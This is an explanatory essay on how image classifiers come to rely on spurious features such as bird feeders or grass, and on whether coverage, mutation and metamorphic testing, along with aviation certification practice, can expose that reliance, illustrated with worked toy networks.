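# Coverage, mutation and metamorphic testing of neural networks for reliance on spurious features

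## Spurious features and the vocabulary of software testing

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "hummingbird" or "freight car". Developers collect labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. This process doesn't specify which features of the photographs the classifier should use. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for photographs that show a bird feeder but no hummingbird. They found some that four different classifiers, all trained on ImageNet (a public collection of photographs in a thousand classes), labelled "hummingbird". Two of these photographs show bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This is probably because about 15 percent of the hummingbird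 photographs used in training show a feeder, another 15 percent show part of one, and no other class contains such feeders.

The feeder is a spurious feature for these classifiers because it correlates with the label in the training data without making the label true, and the model's output depends on it. Reliance on spurious features has other names, such as shortcut learning and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that the communities using these names mostly cite their own members.

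Software engineers have long had ways to find faults that ordinary use of a program does not reveal. Three of these, coverage criteria, mutation testing and metamorphic testing, now have versions for neural networks. Would any of them have exposed the reliance on the feeder?

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A network consists of neurons, which are small units of calculation, in successive layers. In the simplest design each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer before by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum; the result is the neuron's activation. At the end, every class gets a raw score, its logit:

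logit = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations in the next-to-last layer, w₁ to wₙ are the weights that link those neurons to the class, and b is a constant. The network then turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training adjusts all the weights little by little to reduce the errors on the labelled examples.

That sum does not separate the bird from the feeder. If a neuron is active whenever a feeder is in view, and feeders occur only in hummingbird pictures, then a positive weight from that neuron to "hummingbird" reduces the training error, so training tends to produce one. Neuhaus and colleagues regrouped the terms of the sum so that each group followed one way the training pictures of a class vary, and one of the leading groups for hummingbirds responded to feeders. Two people checked such groups for all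 thousand classes and agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 of the classes.

### Correlation, reliance and harm

Neuhaus and colleagues define the correlation between a feature and a class in terms of images alone, without reference to a classifier. They write C for the set of all images that contain the class object and S for the set of all images that contain the feature. The feature is correlated with the class if it often occurs together with the object but some images in S are not in C. For example, feeders are correlated with hummingbirds because many feeders have a hummingbird at them and some have none.

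Reliance is a property of the model. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with all else held fixed, changes the model's output. To establish that a model relies on the feeder, one would have to remove the feeder from the image, leave the bird unchanged, and compare the outputs. "Output" can mean the label or the probability assigned to it, and the choice can affect whether a test detects reliance. If removing the feeder lowers the probability of "hummingbird" from 0.95 to 0.80, the model relies on the feeder to some degree, even though the label stays the same.

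Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to trigger the class when the object is absent, which is a stricter condition than reliance. The term describes the model's behaviour, not injury to people. It covers two patterns. In the first, a class extends to pictures that should have nothing to do with it. For example, the classifiers labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". In the second, two classes share a feature that is more common in one of them. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifiers labelled many fountains with a jet "fireboat". Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same progression from correlated to spurious to harmful in *Spawrious*, a collection of computer-generated dog pictures.

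This definition of harm is narrower than it may look. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives examples of a network that labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep and a network that fails to recognise a cow because it is on a beach. The first example meets the definition, but the second does not obviously do so, since grass might be necessary for the answer "cow" without being sufficient for it. A developer would surely want to know about both failures, but a method that looks only for features that trigger a class by themselves will miss the second kind.

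### When the background is evidence

Not every use of the background is a mistake. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, but *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that such a correlation can still be useful. For example, the phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so someone could predict the tides from the brightness reasonably well. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found that very few papers used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it would not generalize to unseen data, a human would not use it, or it was socially or ethically harmful.

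Some of these objections can apply to a feature when others do not. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier that had learned to detect a metal token which technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, and whose position differs from hospital to hospital. All four objections apply to the token, but not all of them apply to the grass around a cow, which humans also use as a cue. Defining a spurious feature by whether it makes the label true avoids having to choose among the four, but it also counts some sensible context as spurious, including the grass, since being on grass does not make an animal a cow.

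Measurements confirm that context helps. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on black, white or noisy backgrounds, which lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they removed the objects and filled in the gaps, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3 percent of the pictures on average, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing among a thousand classes. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that models needed the background to classify about 35 percent of their test images correctly. The same study found that this dependence also causes errors. For 87.5 percent of the foreground objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class instead.

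Vision-language models show the same pattern. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, tends to answer "train" when shown railway tracks, according to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025). In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model reported objects in 56 to 65 percent of the test images built to lack them. Humans also use context, as Geirhos and colleagues note, and react faster when an object appears where they expect it, but their accuracy drops much less than the models' when the context is missing.

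Evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature is therefore a finding about the model, but not yet proof of a fault. The reliance may be a fault, depending on whether the correlation will hold where the model is used.

### Why held-out accuracy does not settle it

Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Geirhos and colleagues use a toy problem to show how this measure can mislead. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could each be used to solve this task: shape, number of white pixels, and position. A rule based on any of them classifies the held-out pictures correctly,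 because those pictures have the same arrangement. The network had learned position, and it did no better than chance when the experimenters moved the stars and moons around.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose that 97 percent of cow pictures show grass and 97 percent of camel pictures show sand, in both the training data and the held-out data. A rule that uses only the ground scores 97 percent, while a rule that uses only the animal might score 96 percent if the animal is sometimes small or half hidden. The wrong rule then has the higher held-out accuracy, and a larger test set only estimates the two scores more precisely. If the correlation were perfect, a flawless rule for the ground and a flawless rule for the animal would agree on every picture, so held-out accuracy could not distinguish them at all.

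In one part of the Spawrious training data, each of four dog breeds appears against its own background in 97 percent of the pictures. Lynch and colleagues then test on pairings of breed and background that never occurred in training. Such a test can reveal a reliance on the background that held-out accuracy hides, but somebody has to suspect the background before they can build the test. Delzer and Bender write that, in practice, the validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high until deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the consequence in fields from medical imaging to genomics, where models with equally strong held-out performance can behave very differently once in use.

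Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to depend less on image backgrounds, a spurious feature. But when they trained a model on images with randomly exchanged backgrounds, it became robust to background changes and lost accuracy on the original images, so reducing reliance on a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy.

Neuhaus and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. They collected 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features, with the feature present and the class object absent, and measured how well a model's probability for the class separates these from genuine pictures of the class. A score of 1 means perfect separation; 0.5 would be chance. A model named ConvNeXt-L reached 84.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet and a score of 0.803. A model named ViT-B had lower accuracy, 81.1 percent, and a better score, 0.850. Across all their models the two numbers do rise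 together, roughly, but accuracy would have picked the wrong one of this pair. (The scores are not failure rates for ordinary use, since a picture entered the collection only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong.)

Held-out accuracy sometimes reflects the problem. Misclassifying fountains as "fireboat" lowers the score, although the score does not show that water jets caused the errors. Errors on pictures of a feeder without a bird do not affect the score, because the test data contain no such pictures.

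### Testing ordinary code

A program can likewise pass all its tests and still contain a fault. For example, a function might compute the price of admission to a swimming pool. The basic price is 10, residents aged 65 or over pay 4 less, and everybody pays 2 more at weekends.

```
def price(age, resident, weekend):
    p = 10
    if age >= 65 and resident:
        p = p - 4
    if weekend:
        p = p + 2
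    return p
```

The test suite is the set of inputs the tester runs the function on. The oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is right, which in this example is the pool's printed price list.

A coverage criterion lists parts or behaviours of the program and scores the suite by the share that it exercises. Statement coverage counts the lines run. A single test, with a resident aged 70 at a weekend, runs every line and correctly returns 8. Branch coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the tester adds a test with a resident aged 30 on a weekday. Path coverage counts complete routes through the code. The two decisions here create four routes, and these two tests cover two of them. The number of routes can double with each further decision, so testers can seldom test them all.

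Full branch coverage still leaves something out. Both visitors were residents, so a programmer who had forgotten the residence requirement would have passed. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. It requires, besides branch coverage, tests which show that each condition can change the decision on its own. For the discount, three tests suffice:

| Visitor | 65 or over | Resident | Discount |
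|---|---|---|---|
| Resident aged 70 | true | true | yes |
| Resident aged 30 | false | true | no |
| Non-resident aged 70 | true | false | no |

The two residents differ only in age group and get different results, which shows the effect of age. The two visitors aged 70 differ only in residence, and their results also differ. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that American aviation authorities expect this level of testing for the most critical flight software. They defend coverage only as one measure of how complete the testing was, which engineers use because nobody has found an objective measure of software quality and no one can test every input.

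MC/DC and the definition of reliance both involve changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the outcome changes. In the pool example, a changed outcome confirms that residence matters, as it should, whereas in the hummingbird example, a changed outcome when only the feeder changes would reveal a fault.

Mutation testing turns attention to the suite itself. The tester makes copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the suite on them. Such a copy is a mutant, and the suite kills it if some test distinguishes it from the original. Consider four mutants of the pool function:

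- One replaces `and` with `or`. The resident of 30 now gets the discount, so even the suite for branch coverage kills it.
- One drops the residence condition. It survives the branch suite, but the non-resident of 70 kills it.
- One replaces `age >= 65` with `age > 65`. It survives all three tests in the table, and only a resident of exactly 65 can kill it.
- One replaces `age >= 65` with `age > 64`. If ages are whole numbers, this mutant behaves exactly like the original and no test can kill it.

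The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave like the original. The branch suite scores one out of three and the MC/DC suite two out of three. A surviving mutant points to a missing test, in this case a test of a visitor on her sixty-fifth birthday.

### Testing without the right answer

All of this assumed a price list, but often there is none. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic oracle, a human has to judge the outputs. Coverage doesn't solve this problem, because a suite can run every line of a program while nobody knows whether the results are right.

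Metamorphic testing can reveal some faults in a program even when the tester doesn't know the correct outputs. *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a program that computes the sine. Few people know the sine of 1 (in radians) by heart, but sin(π + x) = −sin(x) for every x. A tester can therefore run the program on 1, the source input, and on π + 1, the follow-up input, and check that one output is the negative of the other. This required relationship between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

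Suppose the program computes sine with the approximation x − x³/6, which is accurate only near zero. It returns about 0.83 for the source input and about −7.70 for the follow-up input. These outputs violate the relation, so the tester can tell that the program has a fault without knowing the correct sine of either input.

A relation that holds proves much less, since a program that returns 0 for every input also satisfies this one, as does a program that returns twice the sine. A metamorphic test can catch only errors that violate the chosen relation. For photographs, Tian and colleagues use relations about what should happen to the label when the object or its surroundings are corrupted, which at least bear on whether the network relies on spurious features.

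Coverage testing produces a coverage score, mutation testing a mutation score, and metamorphic testing a count of violated relations. Two classifiers can have the same held-out accuracy on images of hummingbirds even though one relies on the bird and the other on a feeder in the background. A test result is useful for detecting reliance on spurious features only if it differs between these two classifiers because one of them relies on the feeder.

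## How testing a network differs from testing code, with a worked example

Two classifiers that differ in this way can be small enough to work through by hand. The network below is a made-up example that uses only two inputs to decide whether a picture shows a cow. The object input is +1 if a cow is present and −1 if not. The background input is +1 if grass is present and −1 if not.

Each input feeds one hidden neuron, which outputs 1 if its input is +1 and 0 if its input is −1. The network then computes a score from the outputs of these two neurons:

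score = 0.4 · object + 0.6 · background − 0.5

The answer is "cow" if the score is above 0 and "no cow" otherwise. Only four pictures are possible:

| Picture | Object neuron | Background neuron | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | cow |
| Cow without grass | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | no cow |
| Grass without a cow | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | cow |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no cow |

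The network's answer depends only on the grass, so it gets the two middle pictures wrong. Suppose the test suite contains only the first and last pictures. A developer would get such a suite by holding out some of the training pictures for testing, if every cow in the training pictures stood on grass and every picture without a cow had no grass.

### What each method reports

The network classifies both test pictures correctly, so its accuracy is 100 percent. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold, which is 0 here. It is also 100 percent, because the picture of the cow on grass activates both neurons.

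For MC/DC, the two neurons are the conditions and the answer is the decision. The suite covers neither neuron, because both change between its two pictures. Adding a picture of the cow without grass would cover the background neuron, because it differs from the cow on grass only in the background and gets a different answer. No picture can cover the object neuron, so full MC/DC is impossible for this network. The answer is "cow" with grass and "no cow" without it, whether or not a cow is there.

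Mutation testing can be applied here with two mutants, each with one weight deleted. Without the background weight, the cow on grass scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and the answer becomes "no cow", so the suite kills this mutant. Without the object weight, the four scores are 0.1, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.5, which give the same four answers as the original network. This mutant therefore counts as equivalent to the original, and the mutation score excludes it. The suite kills the one remaining mutant, so the score is 100 percent, even though the excluded mutant shows that the network gives the same answers with no connection to the cow.

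A metamorphic test can start from the cow on grass and remove the grass. The answer should stay "cow", but the score falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and the answer flips, which exposes the reliance on grass. If the test removes the cow instead, the score falls to 0.1 and the answer is still "cow". A relation that requires the label to change would catch this error, but one that also allows the same label with less certainty would miss it.

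### The same tests on a sound network

Swapping the two weights gives a network that answers correctly on all four pictures:

score = 0.6 · object + 0.4 · background − 0.5

The scores are now 0.5 for the cow on grass, 0.1 for the cow without grass, −0.1 for the grass without a cow and −0.5 for neither. With the same two test pictures, the methods give these results:

| Method | Network that relies on grass | Sound network |
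|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Mutation score | 100% | 100% |
| Best possible MC/DC | 1 of 2; object neuron unmet | 1 of 2; background neuron unmet |
| Remove grass, keep cow | violated | holds |
| Remove cow, keep grass (lower certainty accepted) | holds | holds |

Only the background test gives a different verdict. The MC/DC scores are equal, and the difference lies in which neuron fails to change the answer. (The same is true of the equivalent mutant, which lacks the object weight in one network and the background weight in the other.)

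The tester can use that difference only if they know which neuron represents the grass. If the neurons were just numbered 1 and 2, the tester would learn that one of them cannot change the answer, but not whether that is good or bad. Neurons in large networks have no such names. The people who checked feature groups for Neuhaus and colleagues had to look at pictures to work out what each group responded to. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, and then no short name for it would be correct.

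MC/DC can still help indirectly. To cover whichever neuron can be covered, the tester needs a picture of a cow without grass or grass without a cow. The tester can then find the first network's mistake by comparing its output with the right answer, which must come from an oracle because MC/DC doesn't supply it.

Larger networks bring a further difficulty, because neurons take many values and not just 0 and 1. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt MC/DC by looking at whether neurons switch between active and inactive. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if the earlier neuron switches, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches too. But a neuron can stay active and still change its value a great deal. In one of their own small examples, the later neuron computes this sum from three earlier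 ones:

2 · first − 7 · second + 1 · third

Between the two inputs, the first neuron falls from 0.4 to 0, the second rises from 0 to 2, and the third stays at 0. The sum drops from 0.8 to −14. Under the definition, the second neuron has not switched, because a value of exactly 0 counts as active, so the later neuron's switch is attributed to the first neuron. But the first neuron accounts for only 0.8 of the drop, and the second accounts for the other 14. If the second neuron had stayed at 0, the sum would have ended at 0 and the later neuron would not have switched. In code, MC/DC shows that a condition can change the decision on its own, but this version can attribute a switch to one neuron when a change in another caused it.

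### Where the comparison with code breaks down

The price list for the swimming pool in the previous section limits the discount to residents, so a tester can check the program against that rule. Aviation engineers work from similar written requirements for what a system "shall" do, and trace each one to the code that implements it. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the intended behaviour of a learned system instead emerges from training, and nobody can trace a requirement directly to weights that humans cannot interpret. The cow classifier's labelled pictures are the closest thing it has to a specification. If every cow in them stands on grass, "answer cow when there is a cow" and "answer cow when there is grass" fit them equally well.

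A network also has no branches that a programmer meant. The line `if age >= 65 and resident` separates groups of visitors whom the pool wanted to treat differently, so it makes sense to ask whether the tests include each group. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and a single picture can execute all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that one test case can give 100 percent coverage, which is true of the lines of code but not always of the neurons. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, measured neuron coverage on three small networks that read handwritten digits. Ten random inputs activated 30.5 percent of the neurons on average. In one of the three, LeNet-1, two inputs were enough for 100 percent, and many more failures turned up after that point. (Whether coverage tracks errors in larger experiments is a separate question, which the next section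 takes up.)

A fault in a network often has no single location. The programmer who forgot the residence requirement left two words out of one line, but in the grass-reliant network, neither the object weight of 0.4 nor the background weight of 0.6 is wrong by itself. In a correct network, the object weight is enough to reach "cow" alone and the background weight is not. Changing only one of the weights, or only the threshold, can't achieve both. For instance, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 makes the network recognise the cow without grass, but it still classifies the empty meadow as a cow.

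This is why developers usually retrain a network where they would patch a program. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of their paper, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) suggest retraining on the failures that testing finds. The perceptron rule, one of the oldest training methods, shows what can happen. When the network wrongly answers "no cow", the rule adds a fixed step, say 0.2, to the weight of every active neuron and to the constant. When the network wrongly answers "cow", it subtracts the step from the same places. Suppose a tester has found only the cow without grass. One round of retraining gives:

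score = 0.6 · object + 0.6 · background − 0.3

The cow without grass now scores 0.3, which is correct. But the empty meadow also scores 0.3, up from 0.1, so that mistake has become worse, while accuracy on the original two test pictures is still 100 percent. If the tester then finds the empty meadow and retrains on it, the background weight drops to 0.4 and the constant to −0.5, which gives the sound network. Real training involves many more weights and pictures, but correcting one failure can still change numbers that other answers depend on, so every earlier test has to run again.

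One wrong output is also weaker evidence of a fault in a network than in code. If the price function charges a resident of 70 the full price, it has a fault, however many other prices are right. Developers expect an image classifier to make some mistakes, so they measure how often it makes them. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define a model's true accuracy as its average over all the images it could meet in use, which developers can only estimate from a sample. They point out that the tolerable failure rate can be very low, such as the one failure in 10,000 uses that the strictest level of one international standard allows for parts that operate only occasionally. To support that rate with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need the classifier to make no errors on a random sample of roughly 30,000 of the images it will meet.

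Such a rate can hide reliance on a spurious feature. The grass-reliant network makes few mistakes where cows and grass nearly always go together, but it is wrong in half the pictures from a region where the presence of grass matches the presence of a cow only half the time. Goldman and Tsotsos give every X-ray taken at one hospital over a year as an example of a sample that could count as random, provided that the images don't change much from year to year. But it would be random only for that hospital. The pneumonia classifier had learned to detect a metal token, so even a perfect sample from one hospital would be little help in predicting how it would perform at another that puts the token somewhere else.

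### What structural coverage is for

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code, such as its lines and branches, the tests run, rather than how many of its requirements they check. Engineers who follow DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests reached. They have to explain any part the tests did not reach. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody asked for.

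Suppose a programmer had left this line in the pool function after trying something out:

```
if age == 99: p = 0
```

Free entry at 99 isn't on the price list, so anyone writing tests from the list would have no reason to include a visitor of that age. Every price they check would be right, but branch coverage would show that the condition was never true. Someone would then ask why the line is there and remove it. Coverage finds the unrequested behaviour because ordinary tests don't trigger it.

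Nobody asked for the background weight in the cow network either. But every picture of a cow on grass activates the background neuron, so this part of the network counts as tested. Training gives weight to a spurious feature because it often occurs together with the label, and ordinary test pictures of the class tend to contain it for the same reason. Structural coverage is good at exposing unrequested behaviour that tests rarely trigger, so it is poorly suited to exposing reliance on a spurious feature, which tests usually trigger often.

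### Coverage in aviation guidance for learned components

DO-178C requires more coverage for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Level C software needs statement coverage, level B also needs branch coverage, and level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, needs MC/DC as well.

The corresponding standard for machine learning is unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are drafting it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, and limited the first edition to level C and below and to models that do not keep learning in use. A EUROCAE page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will not cover learned components at the two higher levels, where DO-178C requires branch coverage or MC/DC, so the two bodies do not have to decide for this edition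 what would replace those measures.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, write that the usual structural measures lose their power to discriminate when the software is a network. They report that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has described six characteristics for judging a trained model:

- precision, meaning how closely its outputs match the expected ones
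- behaviour, inside and outside its intended conditions
- expected error
- level of confidence
- sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes
- completeness of the data

None of the six is about which neurons the tests activated. Sensitivity comes closest to a test for reliance, and it would expose the network that relies on grass if the tester changed the grass. A tester who only added a little noise to the pictures might miss that reliance.

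The FAA has agreed on a way to approve one neural network at the low-risk level D. The network is a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's submission described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also emphasises data. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning lists complete and representative data sets among the challenges it addresses, along with the absence of "unintended behaviour". *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) connects this guidance with coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a cow detector, the domain might list kinds of ground, weather and light. This seems more promising for spurious features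 than counting neurons, because testers working from a list that includes both grass and sand would look for cows on sand. The approach still depends on someone thinking to include the ground in the list.

These rules may change soon. EASA (2026) released a new edition of its concept paper for comment until August. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency has not yet responded to comments on its first proposed AI regulations.

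### Could high coverage be a sign of shared bias?

A network's neurons respond to whatever was useful in the training pictures. If the test pictures come from the same source, they contain the same things and activate the same neurons. High coverage may then show only that the two sets of pictures are similar and share the same biases.

Neuron coverage can be badly misleading. In the cow network, the original test suite reaches full coverage without exposing the fault. Replacing it with two beach pictures, one with a cow and one without, lowers coverage to 50 percent, because neither picture contains grass and the background neuron stays inactive. But these pictures do expose the fault, because the network misses the cow and accuracy falls to 50 percent.

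Goldman and Tsotsos make a similar argument about held-out accuracy. They cite evidence that classifiers trained on two well-known image collections did much worse on new test pictures, even though these were collected using the original procedure. They conclude that developers should assess how a model reaches its decisions. Neuron coverage records which neurons inside the model were active, but not whether the model should have relied on them.

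Defenders of coverage can reply that it is only meant to check completeness. Sekhon describes its purpose as ensuring that at least one test input exercises each part of the network's decision logic. On this view, the beach suite's 50 percent is a useful warning because half the network went untested. The sensible response is to add the beach pictures to the old suite, which gives full coverage and exposes the fault. Defenders don't have to claim that full coverage proves a network sound, just as nobody claims this for code.

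The strongest version of the reply is that neuron coverage is too coarse. Sekhon proposes a criterion that also counts combinations of neurons. For the two hidden neurons of the cow network, it would require all four combinations of active and inactive. The original suite produces only "both active" and "both inactive". The missing combinations correspond to a cow without grass and grass without a cow, which are the pictures that expose the reliance. A finer criterion can therefore direct testers to inputs that break the correlation in the training data, so the shared-bias argument does not refute every form of coverage.

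It is harder to say how well this would work in a large network. Sekhon's criterion applies to groups of three neurons, and LeNet-5, a small network by current standards, has 651,720 of these. Across the three digit-recognition networks, 550 inputs generated to raise coverage reached an average of 98.5 percent neuron coverage but only 31 percent coverage under Sekhon's criterion. Most of the missing combinations will have no meaning as simple as "cow without grass", and some may be impossible to produce with any realistic picture.

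The tester also needs to know the right answer for each new picture. Sekhon's experiments compared several networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of error, but found that this method misses failures when all the networks give similar wrong answers. Networks that learned from the same pictures are likely to make similar mistakes when a spurious feature is involved. The four classifiers that mistook bees on a feeder for a hummingbird all agreed, so comparing them would have revealed no error.

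## Neuron coverage and the experiments on whether it tracks errors

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that also found errors by comparing networks. It altered images until several networks trained for the same task disagreed, while trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs had left inactive. Pei and colleagues held that at least one test should activate each neuron, much as software testers expect each line of code to be run. Researchers have since proposed many other criteria for scoring a test suite. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers and listed 48 criteria for feedforward networks, where activations pass from layer to layer without loops.

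Most of this work assumes that a test suite with higher coverage is more likely to uncover errors. Several groups have checked this assumption by experiment.

### Criteria that look at one neuron at a time

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each of them ranged from 0 to 1 over the training data. Three test images produce these activations:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
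|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Neuron coverage depends on a threshold t that the tester chooses:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed t for at least one input / all neurons

With t = 0.5, only neurons 1 and 2 count, so coverage is 50 percent. With t = 0.25, neuron 3 counts too and coverage is 75 percent, although neither the network nor the images have changed.

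In 2018 Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k · all neurons)

With k = 4 there are 16 sections. Neuron 1 reaches one of its sections, neurons 2 and 3 reach two each, and neuron 4 reaches one, which gives 6/16 or 37.5 percent. The value 1.3 adds nothing here because it lies outside the training range. Boundary coverage counts just such values:

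boundary coverage = regions reached above or below the training range / (2 · all neurons)

Only neuron 1 goes outside its range, and only above it, so the score is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, which gives 1/4.

Top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer:

top-k coverage = neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input / all neurons

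With k = 2, images A and B select neurons 1 and 2, and image C selects neurons 1 and 3. The score is 3/4.

On ordinary cow pictures, a neuron that responds to grass raises neuron coverage, as in the cow network, and probably top-k coverage too. It would rarely raise boundary coverage, because grass usually looks similar in test and training pictures, so the neuron's output stays within its training range. None of the four scores depends on how the neuron affects the network's answer.

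### Criteria that look at connections, distances and correlations

The sign-sign form of MC/DC, which Sun and colleagues proposed, does take account of effects, at least on the next layer. Its score is the fraction of pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that are covered. If three neurons feed two others, there are six pairs. If only the first of the three switches between two test images, and both later neurons switch with it, those images cover two of the six pairs, or 33 percent. The tester has to compare every image with every other, which means 499,500 comparisons for a suite of 1,000.

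Surprise adequacy, from a 2019 paper by Kim, Feldt and Yoo, measures how far a test input is from the training data, as the network represents both. The tester records the activations in a chosen layer for every training input. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the training input nearest to the test input among those of the predicted class, and then the training input of any other class that is nearest to that one:

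surprise = distance from test input to nearest of same class / distance from that one to nearest of another class

If the distances are 2 and 4, the surprise is 0.5. A likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training activations cluster around those of the test input, and counts a low density as high surprise. To get a coverage score, the tester divides the range of surprise values into sections. With four equal sections between 0 and 2, a suite with surprises of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 reaches the first and third sections, so surprise coverage is 50 percent.

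A photograph of a feeder without a hummingbird may not be surprising in this sense. If the network responds to the feeder as it did in training, the photograph's activations will be close to those of pictures that do contain hummingbirds, so the pictures a tester should examine could have the lowest surprise.

NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023, does without thresholds and sections. It uses the covariance of two neurons, which is the average product of their deviations from their own means over the test suite. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons:

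NLC = (1/m²) · sum of |covariance| over all ordered pairs of neurons, each neuron paired with itself included

The measure then adds up the scores of all layers. Yuan and colleagues wanted it to describe how a layer's activations are spread out and related to each other, and a wider spread raises the score.

A spurious correlation also raises NLC, as the cow network from the previous section shows. Its held-out suite, a cow on grass and a picture with neither, gives the two neurons variances of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25, so NLC is 4 · 0.25 / 4 = 0.25. When the tester adds the two pictures that expose the reliance on grass, a cow without grass and grass without a cow, the variances are still 0.25 but the covariance is 0, so NLC falls to 0.125. A real network has many more neurons, and new pictures will usually also widen the spread, so NLC could rise or fall. But it still counts correlation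 between neurons as coverage, even though the tester needs to break the correlation between cow and grass.

### How coverage guides a test generator

A coverage score can also guide the search for new tests. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, describe a typical generator, which they built for text. It starts with a queue of ordinary inputs, called seeds. The program takes the next seed, makes several altered copies and runs the network on them. To alter a copy, it replaces words with synonyms, changes a verb's tense or repeats something. If a copy keeps its meaning but changes the network's answer, the program saves it as a failure. If the answer stays the same but coverage goes up, the program adds the copy to the queue to alter again later. It discards all other copies and stops at a fixed number of inputs.

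The program therefore uses a metamorphic relation, not coverage, to decide what counts as a failure. The relation requires the network's answer to stay the same when the input's meaning does. Coverage only determines which harmless copies are altered further. A generator can reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature, such as grass when recognizing cows, only if one of its alterations changes that feature. If it only adds noise or shifts the picture, it cannot produce a cow on sand, whatever the coverage score.

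The choice of criterion can also cause useful tests to be discarded. A generator that starts from the cow network's two held-out pictures and keeps only inputs that raise NLC would discard the cow without grass, since adding it lowers the score from 0.25 to about 0.17. It would also discard the grass without a cow.

### The problem of suite size

Early papers usually supported a new coverage criterion by adding adversarial inputs to a test suite and showing that coverage went up. An adversarial input has been changed slightly, often too little for a human to notice, to make the network answer wrongly. Guo and colleagues count nine studies that enlarged suites with error-revealing inputs in this way, and five that kept the suite size constant.

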